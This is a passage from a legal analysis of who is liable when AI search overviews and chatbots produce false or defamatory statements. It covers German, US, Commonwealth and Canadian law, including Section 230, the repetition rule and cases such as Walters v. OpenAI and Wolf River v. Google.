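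The court ordered Google to stop making the listed claims about these two publishers. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for members of management. The court issued the order even though later overviews were corrected, because Google hadn't signed the undertaking and couldn't rule out that the system would repeat the old claims.

The publishers did not ask for damages, which under section 823 of the Civil Code would require them to show that Google had acted intentionally or negligently. It may be difficult to call one wrong answer among billions negligent, but easier if the operator leaves it up for weeks after a complaint. The judgment doesn't settle this. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, says that once a court treats AI output as the provider's own, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the output itself. That is a fair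 summary for injunctions, but for damages a court would still have to decide what counts as negligence when no employee has read the answer.

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal. A spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews works in general (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). That description fits paragraph 35, which concerns claims missing from the sources, but not paragraph 34. That paragraph concerns rewording and restructuring the results, which is how AI Overviews generally works.

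No decision on the appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Higher Regional Court in Munich will make the final decision in these interim proceedings, because German procedure doesn't allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The same applies to the Berlin case. One of the parties would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit to get a ruling from the federal court.

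Germany's Federal Court of Justice may rule on a company's chatbot before it rules on an AI overview. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for what its website chatbot told patients. The court rejected the practice's defence that the chatbot was a third party, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). But the practice used the chatbot to advertise its own doctors, whereas a search engine directs users to other people's pages. The federal court could therefore uphold the ruling without deciding whether an AI overview is the search operator's own statement.

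An earlier order from Hamburg is closer to the Munich case. In September 2025 LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, from spreading a false statement about Campact, a German campaigning association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the statement appeared in a German-language post on the @grok account on X, and that the court based its jurisdiction on this German focus. A post on the chatbot's own account is much easier to attribute to the company than a summary above a list of links.

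Vetrugno sees convergence in these rulings and in one from Frankfurt that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, but he doesn't include the Berlin judgment. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), which covers both the Munich and Berlin rulings, describes an emerging debate, and that seems more accurate. The courts largely agree that companies can't escape liability by blaming their chatbots, but they disagree about search engines, whose answers come partly from third parties.

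### Other EU countries

EU law has no common rule on defamation, and the regulation that decides which country's law applies to most cross-border wrongs excludes claims about personality rights. Each country therefore uses its own law to decide who made a statement. The Digital Services Act applies in all of them, however, and the EU Court of Justice could decide for all of them whether a generated answer counts as information provided by somebody else. The Munich judges answered that question without referring it to the Court of Justice. They also held that the EU's AI Act gave the publishers no claim, since it only lets people complain to a supervisory authority.

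The order may still have effects outside Germany. Google asked LG München I to limit the order to Germany, but the court refused because EU rules require other member states to recognise its judgments. If Google showed the same accusation to a German-speaking user in Vienna, the publishers could argue that it had broken the order.

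## Does Section 230 protect a generated answer in the United States?

American courts must also decide whose statement an AI overview is, and the answer matters more there than in Germany. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a blogger falsely accuses a shopkeeper of fraud, the shopkeeper can sue the blogger but not the company that hosts the blog, unless the company's staff helped write the accusation.

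A complaint doesn't end this protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), anonymous posts had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts and complained to America Online repeatedly, but a federal appeals court held that the company was immune. A German operator that ignores a justified complaint about an obvious violation can be liable for somebody else's words, but an American one generally can't.

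### What counts as helping to create content

Every service contributes something to what it displays, even if only the typeface, so courts needed a way to tell which contributions matter under Section 230. Many use the test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. It made users choose answers from menus about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would live with children, and housing groups argued that this was unlawful discrimination.

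The court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com therefore had no immunity for the answers it had required, but kept it for a box where users could write whatever they liked. The judges added that a website may correct spelling or shorten a post, but an editor who cuts the word "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork" has created the libel.

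Search engines have done well under this test. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Texan sued after searching for his own name and finding a Google snippet that seemed to connect him with indecency with a child. The source was a list of court decisions that put his unrelated case next to a child indecency case, and the snippet ran the two entries together. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held that Google had only made automated edits, such as removing spaces and changing the font, and was immune even though it had kept the result up after he complained.

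In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), genuine locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo for showing map pins based on false or vague locations from scammers posing as local locksmiths. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that converting other people's location information into pins, by the same method for everyone, did not make that information the search engines' own.

### The Pellbrook complaint under Section 230

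If Pellbrook Roofing were an American firm suing Google over the forum member's accusation, the five forms of output would probably fare as follows.

| Form | Where the accusation comes from | Immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Link with snippet | The forum member | Yes |
| Quotation | The forum member | Probably |
| Restatement | The forum member's claim in the model's words | Uncertain |
| Merger | The model's combination of two pages | Probably not |
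| Invention | The model | Almost certainly not |

The operator's case for immunity is strongest when the generated answer quotes a source. The answer repeats someone else's words and names their author, and the operator adds nothing that makes the accusation defamatory. The operator would probably stay immune even if it left out the satisfied customer's reply, because Section 230 protects decisions about which third-party material to display. Complaints from Pellbrook about the omission wouldn't change that.

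But the quotation has to be real. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois over an overview containing the claim that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his complaint alleges the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If so, Google can't treat the claim as information provided by Wikipedia just because the overview cited it.

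The operator's Section 230 defense is weakest when the model invents a claim, because no other content provider supplied it. Nobody had written that Pellbrook changes its name to avoid paying refunds before the model generated that claim.

The operator's defense is nearly as weak when an overview merges sources, although *O'Kroley* gives it some support. The court protected Google in that case even though the harmful impression came from running together two unrelated items. But the snippet reproduced a page's own words in their original order and did not state that O'Kroley had harmed a child. An overview that reads "its owner has a conviction for fraud" makes an accusation. The model has connected a conviction to a firm that the newspaper never mentioned, which is much like deleting the "not" from a sentence.

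### Why restatement is the hard case

When a model writes "Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears," it is restating the forum member's accusation. The operator can argue that only the accusation is unlawful and that the forum member supplied all of it. Under the Roommates.com test, a service can change the wording without losing protection as long as its changes don't create the illegality. On this argument, turning a post into a sentence would be like turning an address into a map pin.

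The operator could also cite *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). A gossip site's owner had selected users' posts about a high-school teacher and added his own comments, and a jury awarded the teacher $338,000. The trial judge had reasoned that a site loses immunity when it adopts what its users write. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and overturned the award, because adopting a statement doesn't contribute to what makes it defamatory. German courts use a test close to the trial judge's, asking whether the operator has visibly taken responsibility for the content. An American court that followed *Jones* could accept that readers take the overview as Google's word and still find Google immune.

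The argument against protecting the operator is that the statutory definition covers creating information as well as developing it, and a model created this sentence. The software in *Marshall's Locksmith* converted data into a map pin, whereas a language model selects which claims to include and how firmly to state them. Those choices can introduce the unlawful content. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that prosecutors have accused a roofer of fraud, and an overview says "the roofer committed fraud". The newspaper didn't report that, and the roofer may be acquitted.

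The test therefore seems to protect a restatement only if it keeps the source's meaning, including any doubt the source expressed. The forum member expressed none, so Google would have a reasonable argument for immunity in Pellbrook's case. To be sure, a court would have to compare the answer with the page, as the Munich judges did.

### Advertisements written with Meta's help

The closest rulings so far concern scam ads on Facebook. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over ads in which scammers had used his likeness, arguing that Meta's software had helped put the ads together. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case on Section 230 grounds. According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to its clients, the court treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact.

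On 24 March 2026 another judge in the same court, Richard Seeborg, decided two similar cases in opposite ways. In both, scammers promoted Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and then sold their own shares.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors complained about Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to improve advertisements. If a scammer typed in a promise of astronomical weekly returns, the tool would produce many versions with extra text, images and video. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have produced the language without the scammers' prompting, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". He rejected the Section 230 defence at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

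In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the scammers used the plaintiffs' likenesses in false endorsements, and the plaintiffs objected that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed this claim under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers alone had decided to lie and that Meta's tools for distributing advertisements were content-neutral.

In search, these rulings would protect Google when it ranks the forum thread first, but not necessarily when its model writes a sentence based on the thread. Law professor Eric Goldman suggests in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* could be read to protect text a model copies word for word but not new text. Under that reading, Section 230 would cover quotations but no paraphrases.

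*Bouck* can be read more narrowly, because the investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements itself, which is closer to inventing content than to restating it accurately. But operators can't take much comfort from that reading, because the promise of huge returns came from the scammers, and Seeborg was still unwilling to treat the tool's wording of it as theirs.

Not every court accepts that ranking is neutral. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which had shown a child a video of the dangerous "Blackout Challenge". The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that if recommendations are at risk, generative AI features may be too. The Second and Ninth Circuits had earlier protected recommendation algorithms, in cases about Hamas posts on Facebook and a social network's group suggestions.

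Seeborg nevertheless dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June. He reasoned that if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the plaintiffs' claim was in substance one of securities fraud, and a 1998 federal statute bars such suits under state law. In July another judge dismissed two more penny-stock cases against Meta for the same reason. An appeal in *Bouck* would mostly concern securities law, so a higher court may never review what Seeborg wrote about generative AI.

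All these rulings came early in their cases. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a summary by another law firm, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at this stage when plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content. Meta could still have won on immunity later if evidence had shown that its tools changed little.

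### Wolf River and the lawsuit that never happened

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI Overviews. In September 2024 its employees found an overview which stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but never Wolf River. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) goes through the overview's sources one at a time:

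- An article in the *Minnesota Star Tribune* about hidden fees didn't report any lawsuit by the attorney general against Wolf River.
- A customer review on Angie's List didn't mention such a lawsuit either.
- The attorney general's 2022 announcement named ten parties, and Wolf River wasn't one of them.
- A local radio station's report on the same lawsuit didn't mention Wolf River at all.

This looks like the kind of merger the Munich court dealt with. The overview's main claim is false and appears in none of the sources, so Section 230 should give Google little protection here.

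Other parts of the overview are less clear. PPC Land reported that none of the sources mentioned Wolf River, but the complaint alleges this only of the announcement and the radio report. The overview also mentioned high-pressure selling, and the complaint doesn't deny that customers had complained of this when it compares the first overview with the reviews. If Google raised Section 230, a court might have to separate the claim about a lawsuit, which the model made up from reports about other firms, from complaints that customers had posted.

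No court has decided that point. Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court in June. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the 30 days began with a March letter that put Wolf River's losses at $24.7 million. The post describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and can identify customers it lost, one of whom cancelled a $150,000 contract. No later ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

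### Starbuck, Keene and the missing defence

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025, more than a year after Google merged Bard, its first chatbot, into Gemini. Press coverage such as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) treats the case as being about Bard, which was the subject of Starbuck's first complaints to Google in 2023. Judge Meghan Adams lists the statements in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), including accusations of sexual assault and a claim that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI also invented its sources, and Google does not contend that the statements are true.

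Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. Delaware sets a very low bar at this stage, since a claim only has to be possible. She even accepted, for now, the AI's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google called that statement unreliable because the lawsuit rests on the AI getting things wrong.

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged publication, actual malice (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is) or damages. It did not raise Section 230 as a defense, and it assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams therefore had no reason to consider whether the statements were Google's own content or someone else's.

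Google's defence against Keene has been similar, judging by published reports. In a January brief described in Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company argued that its disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking overviews as fact. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's account of the suit doesn't mention a Section 230 defence.

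Google hasn't publicly explained why it has not raised Section 230 in either case. The most likely reason is that an invented life sentence or shooting would make a poor test case. Google may win without the defense, and if it raised the defense and lost, every later claimant could cite the ruling. A defendant can normally raise Section 230 after a motion to dismiss fails, so Google hasn't conceded the point by not raising it yet.

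Keene's new complaint adds an overview from September 2026 that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene denies that he was ever a kingpin, but he did go to prison before he helped the FBI, and journalists may have used the word. If they did, the overview repeated a source's description, and Google would have a Section 230 argument that it lacks for the life sentence.

### The scholarly dispute

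In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still described Section 230's application to AI summaries as undecided. Few scholars defend immunity for claims that a model makes up, so the main disagreement is over answers derived from other people's pages.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued for immunity in a 2023 Techdirt essay. She reasoned that a language model responds to a user's prompt and draws on text that other people wrote, much like earlier snippets and autocomplete suggestions.

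The statute's wording offers some support for this view. It protects "interactive computer services", which it defines to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or organize, reorganize or translate it. A summary is a digest in the ordinary sense. But the definition only establishes who can claim immunity. A newspaper's website is an interactive computer service too, but the newspaper can still lose a libel suit over an article by its own reporter.

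Justice Neil Gorsuch used the same phrase to suggest a limit when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. He said that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and so is not protected. He made the remark during oral argument, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute as members of Congress, also said in 2023 that it doesn't cover generative AI. Judges may give their view limited weight, since they interpret what Congress passed rather than what its sponsors said 27 years later.

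Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution, has argued against Section 230 immunity for AI-generated content since 2023. He wrote in a post on the Munich ruling, which Spill republished as *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, that Google's AI could face liability under American law even though Google Search couldn't. According to the summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion he recorded six days after the Starbuck ruling, Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) also treats AI overviews as a simpler case than social media feeds, where platforms choose among posts that other people wrote.

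Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, makes the fullest case against immunity. Krista Baughman has a stake in the issue because her firm represents Starbuck, and she argued his side before Judge Adams less than a month after the article came out. She points out that people value generative AI because it produces something new, since a chatbot that only copied websites would be a redundant search engine. She answers the objection that a model merely remixes existing text with Volokh's reply that human speakers do the same and are still liable for the defamatory sentences they put together.

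Her argument from accountability is the most persuasive. The victim of an ordinary online libel can in theory sue whoever wrote it, even if Section 230 protects the platform. When a model makes up an accusation, there is no human author, so immunity for the operator would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Munich court reasoned similarly about the publishers.

That argument is much weaker when an answer accurately restates a source. Pellbrook could sue the forum member if it could identify them. Baughman's reply to the remix argument focuses on cases where the false claim had not existed in any form before the chatbot made it. Her article therefore gives good reasons to deny immunity for merged or invented claims, but it doesn't settle the harder case of accurate restatement.

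Operators may try to keep Section 230 protection by following Crowell & Moring's advice to platforms, which is to keep the AI closer to organizing users' content than to making new statements, label what it writes, and keep evidence that its output derives from what users posted. A search operator that followed this advice would quote and name its sources more often, because that makes the origin of a claim easiest to prove.

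### What happens without immunity

An operator that loses its immunity can still win the case, because the claimant must prove every element of defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company on ordinary defamation grounds, including lack of negligence (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

The argument that gets a claimant past Section 230 can also create the next difficulty. Goldman calls this the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo." The Bouck investors defeated immunity by arguing that Meta had made the false statements, then lost because that argument made theirs a securities claim. Wolf River and Starbuck don't face that problem. But the more firmly they insist that Google is the author of its AI's sentences, the more they will have to show about what people at Google knew, or should have known, about sentences that nobody there wrote.

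## Does it help the operator that the answer repeated a source or carried a warning?

Suppose a forum member falsely writes that Pellbrook Roofing takes deposits and vanishes, and Google's AI overview repeats the accusation accurately. Outside the United States, Google can't rely on Section 230, but it could still argue that it only repeated what somebody else wrote, or that it had warned users that AI makes mistakes. Courts in common-law countries have long rejected the repetition argument when newspapers make it. The warning argument has succeeded in an American case, on unusual facts.

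### The repetition rule

Under the common law, anyone who repeats a defamatory accusation is liable as if they had made it themselves. To defend it as true, they have to prove the accusation itself, not just that somebody made it. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph*, a House of Lords case from 1964, Lord Devlin explained that a publisher can't put "I have been told that" in front of a libel and then escape liability by proving that he had been told.

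So the overview that quotes the forum member by name and date exposes Google to the same claim that the forum member faces. Google would have to prove that the firm kept customers' deposits, not just that somebody wrote in March 2023 that it did. Without this rule, a newspaper could print any rumour by finding one person willing to repeat it, and readers would think just as badly of the firm.

Attribution can still affect what the words mean. Courts read a text as a whole, so an overview that repeated the accusation and then reported that a judge had found it false would probably not be defamatory. Including the satisfied customer's reply would not be enough, because a firm can repair one customer's roof and still keep another's deposit.

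### Links and library catalogues

The rule applies only to people who publish the accusation, which in defamation law means communicating it to at least one other person. Courts in Canada, England and Australia have held that linking to an accusation doesn't count as publishing it.

In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether Jon Newton had published allegedly defamatory articles about Wayne Crookes by linking to them on his website. The majority compared links to footnotes, since both tell readers that something exists without communicating its content. It also noted that people who link to a page can't control later changes to it. The majority held that they publish the page's defamatory content only if they present it in a way that "actually repeats" it. Two other judges would also have treated a link as publication when the text around it endorses the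 defamatory content.

The English case *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation* (2009) had facts close to Pellbrook's. A company sold courses in computer game development under the name Train2Game. Somebody started a forum thread called "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger" (Scheidegger was an old trading name), and Google showed those words among its top results. Mr Justice Eady held that Google was only a "facilitator" and had not published even the snippet, because nobody at Google had taken part in the search.

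Eady compared Google to a library catalogue. A cataloguer isn't responsible for what the books contain, but might be liable under the repetition rule for adding a note that a certain book accuses a living politician of corruption. Google wasn't liable because no person had chosen the snippet's wording.

In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia voted five to two to overturn a defamation award of A$40,000 to George Defteros, a Melbourne criminal lawyer. Google had linked to a 2004 newspaper article that the trial judge found defamatory because it portrayed him as a friend of criminals. She compared Google to a librarian who fetches a book and hands it over with the page marked. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson thought Google was more like a person who gives directions to a shop that sells the newspaper.

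However, Defteros hadn't argued that the search result itself was defamatory, and the two judges noted that a search result can be. Sookman (2022), in *Google's defamation liability*, adds that an operator may be liable if its results endorse a page's allegations or entice users to click.

### Snippets about a "psychic stalker"

Dr Janice Duffy consulted online psychics and later complained about them on the website Ripoff Report. Other people then posted accusations about her there, and a Google search for her name returned snippets such as "Janice Duffy – Psychic Stalker!" She asked Google to remove them, and it declined. In 2015 a South Australian judge awarded her A$100,000.

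Google's appeal failed in 2017 (Tomlinson, 2017, *Case Law, Australia*). The company argued that it couldn't have intended to publish any particular snippet when there were over 60 trillion web pages and 100 billion searches a month. Chief Justice Kourakis replied that Google "intended its search engine to do what it programmed it to do". He also said Google designed the program that "authors the words of the snippet paragraph", though the words came from Ripoff Report.

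Duffy won again in 2023, after the High Court ruled on Defteros. Sookman (2023), in *Search engine liability for defamation*, explains that the judge treated the two cases differently because Duffy's snippets did more than refer to a story. They accused her of stalking and urged people to beware of her. Google settled shortly before the trial on damages.

A restatement belongs with *Duffy*, because anyone who reads "Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears" has received the accusation without clicking on anything. *Crookes* doesn't protect that sentence, because the sentence repeats the defamatory content. *Defteros* doesn't help the operator, because the overview itself is defamatory.

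Google's best common-law authority would be the Train2Game ruling, since nobody at the company chooses the wording of an overview. But that was a 2009 decision by a single judge, Eady, about software that copied words from pages. Eady also relied on the fact that Google couldn't block the offending words without blocking a great deal of innocent material, whereas in Munich Google was able to replace its false overviews with corrected ones. Kourakis's reasoning suits a generated answer better, because a company that builds a system to write answers plainly intends it to write them.

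Since July 2024, New South Wales and some other parts of Australia have exempted search engines from liability for automated results that only identify a web page, for example by its title, a link or an extract. The exemption would probably cover Duffy's snippets today, but it is hard to see how it could cover a paragraph that a model wrote from several pages.

### Reports of court cases and public disputes

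Two defences let people repeat accusations they can't prove, and both depend on how the writer presents the accusation.

The first is fair report, which lets a newspaper report that a witness called a roofer a thief without proving that he is one, because the public has an interest in knowing what happens in courts and other official proceedings. The report has to be fair and accurate, and an overview could meet this condition by naming the proceeding, identifying the right party and distinguishing a charge from a conviction. "A court convicted a man who ran Pellbrook Roofcare of fraud, according to the local newspaper" would probably qualify. The merged version, which attributes the conviction to Pellbrook Roofing's owner, wouldn't. Nor would the overview about Wolf River Electric, if the company is right that the attorney general's announcement never named it.

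Some American courts also require that readers can tell the writer is reporting an official record. In *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985), a magazine blamed a plane crash on an air traffic controller without indicating that this came from an official finding. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to apply the privilege, although the controller lost on other grounds. An overview that states a regulator's finding with only a link symbol to mark the source could have the same problem.

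The second defence is reportage, which covers neutral accounts of a dispute. Under England's Defamation Act 2013, a publisher who gives an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant can rely on the public interest defence without having tried to verify the accusation. For Pellbrook, the overview would have to read something like this:

> In March 2023 a member of a home-repair forum accused Pellbrook Roofing of keeping a £900 deposit. In May another member replied that the firm had arrived late but done a good job.

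Opening with "yes" would defeat the defence, because the answer would no longer be impartial. Even the careful version might fail, because a quarrel over one deposit may not be a matter of public interest. The publisher must also have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Since nobody at Google read the sentence, Google would have to argue that a belief about its system in general is enough.

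The American version of this defence is narrower. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court protected a newspaper that had accurately reported a prominent conservation group's attack on several scientists, along with their replies. The ruling covered serious charges by a responsible, prominent organisation against public figures. An anonymous complaint about a roofer meets neither condition. Many state courts have never accepted the defence.

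### Innocent dissemination

The common law also protects some people who unknowingly spread a libel. In *Emmens v Pottle* (1885), an English court held that newspaper sellers weren't liable for a libel in a paper they had no reason to suspect. To be protected, a defendant must be a subordinate distributor who neither knew nor should have known of the libel, and whose ignorance wasn't due to carelessness.

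In Duffy's case, Kourakis treated Google as this kind of distributor until Duffy complained, because it had no practical way to review snippets before they appeared. Operators can't practically review overviews in advance either, so they may be able to use the defence for a restatement, at least at first. It is a poor fit for mergers and inventions, because a newspaper seller distributes a libel that someone else wrote, and no person wrote that Pellbrook changes its name to avoid refunds.

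After a complaint, the operator has to act within a reasonable time or lose the defence. In Duffy's case, Google removed pages when she supplied complete web addresses, but Ripoff Report kept changing the addresses to get around this. An expert testified that Google could fairly easily have detected the changes, and Google produced nothing to contradict him. The judge held in 2023 that Google had acted unreasonably by waiting for Duffy to find each new address. Sookman reads the judgment as imposing a duty to keep material down as well as take it down.

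Generated answers make this duty harder to perform. Even if the operator removes the forum thread, the two websites that copied it might remain, and the model could word the accusation differently each time. An Australian court that followed the 2023 judgment would probably not let the operator demand a new complaint for each version.

Eady was more lenient, holding that Google didn't become a publisher while it was trying to remove a page after a complaint. The High Court of Australia treats notice and publication as separate questions. According to Kiefel and Gleeson, notice may be evidence of what the operator knew, which matters for innocent dissemination, but it can't make an operator the publisher of something it hasn't published.

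### Fault in American law

American states inherited the repetition rule, but a claimant there also has to prove fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, public officials and public figures have had to show actual malice. Private individuals and ordinary businesses usually need to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher didn't take reasonable care. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) rules out liability without fault in such cases.

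The quality of the source therefore matters more in the United States. Many states protect a newspaper that reprints a reputable news agency's story without reason to doubt it. An operator whose overview accurately repeated such a story could make a similar argument. An operator whose overview stated one anonymous complaint as fact would find it harder to show reasonable care.

A complaint can change the operator's position. The actual malice test in *Sullivan* applies to the people responsible for the publication, and nobody at Google may know the sentence exists until someone complains about it. A bare denial usually isn't enough to show that the operator knew the claim was false, because guilty people deny things too. A complaint that includes evidence, such as a list of defendants that omits the firm, is stronger proof of that knowledge.

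The timing of publication favours the victim of a generated answer. When a newspaper leaves an article on its website, American courts generally count it as one publication on the day it first appeared, so a later complaint isn't evidence of what the paper knew when it published. But an AI overview may be written afresh for each search, in which case every repetition after a complaint is arguably a new publication by a company that has already seen the evidence.

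### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of anything. He sued OpenAI in Georgia.

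Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots invent things, and knew that this version's data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he had worked out that the accusation was false. A notice under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing by OpenAI, and the terms of use told users to verify what it wrote.

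OpenAI first moved to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output isn't a publication. The court refused without giving reasons, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. But on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

| Ground | Why Walters lost | Would it defeat a roofer accused in an AI overview? |
|---|---|---|
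| No defamatory meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact | Probably not, if ordinary customers believed it |
| No fault | No evidence of negligence, or of the actual malice that Walters needed to prove as a public figure | Perhaps, but less easily after an ignored complaint |
| No damages | He could not recover any | Not if the firm can identify customers it lost |

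Under Georgia law, the first ground depends on whether readers could reasonably understand the words as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb explain. Both the warnings and what Riehl already knew counted against Walters, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings alone would have been enough.

The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended the company, lists OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users among the reasons it wasn't negligent. Under this reasoning, a warning informs readers and is also evidence of care. AEI (2025), an American think tank, welcomed the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users repeatedly and keep working on accuracy.

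Operators have a stronger incentive to add warnings than to improve their answers, because a notice costs them almost nothing. A court could encourage care by giving more credit for warnings that mark a particular doubtful statement, as the coloured numbers did in the car experiment.

The damages ground may matter most in practice. Riehl didn't believe the accusation and never published it, so it went no further. The case would probably have failed under English law too, because the 2013 Act requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. Pellbrook would have to show that the overview had caused it to lose a substantial amount of work, or was likely to.

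LG München I gave users' general wariness of AI much less weight than Cason did, partly because Cason considered one sceptical journalist while the Munich court considered the average user. When Google shows an overview to someone who has simply typed in a firm's name, the facts are closer to the Munich case than to OpenAI's. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's help page warns that AI responses may include mistakes, but few people read a help page before choosing a firm.

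### The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac

A Canadian case suggests that some readers take overviews as fact. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an overview that wrongly identified him as a sex offender. The overview said he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring involving a child, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac has attributed the mistake to articles about another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

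In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. His claim, which CKOM quotes, alleged that Google knew or should have known that its overviews "could return information that was untrue". A warning supports that allegation, because a company that tells users its answers may be wrong can hardly deny knowing it. He also argued that the feature's design was defective and that Google should not have "lesser liability" than if a human spokesperson had made the accusation.

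The defective-design argument could have avoided some of the difficulty of deciding who is speaking. A court would have asked whether Google should have built a system that so easily confuses people who share a surname, much as it might ask whether a car's brakes were safe.

MacIsaac dropped the lawsuit on 29 July 2026. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the notice gave no reasons and that neither side responded to questions. No court had tested his claims, so the case produced no ruling on whether an operator publishes its overviews in the sense that *Crookes* requires.

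## Which rules apply when the harmful content is not defamatory?

MacIsaac could sue Google for defamation because the overview accused him by name. Defamation law protects reputations, so no one can sue under it when an overview misdescribes an operation, recommends a useless cure or repeats propaganda without damaging anyone's reputation. Other laws may apply, but legislators mostly wrote them for particular groups, such as businesses, trademark owners and people whose data a company handles, and someone who has only read something harmful rarely belongs to one of these groups.

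### The surgeons' case in Frankfurt

In July 2025 a group of plastic surgeons asked the Frankfurt Regional Court to stop Google showing an AI overview about penis enlargement. The overview described the internal section of the penis as "severed and moved to the outside". Surgeons cut only the ligaments that hold the penis in place and leave the erectile tissue alone. The applicants feared the description would frighten patients away. Because the overview named none of them, they relied on section 19 of Germany's competition act, which forbids a dominant company to obstruct other businesses unreasonably.

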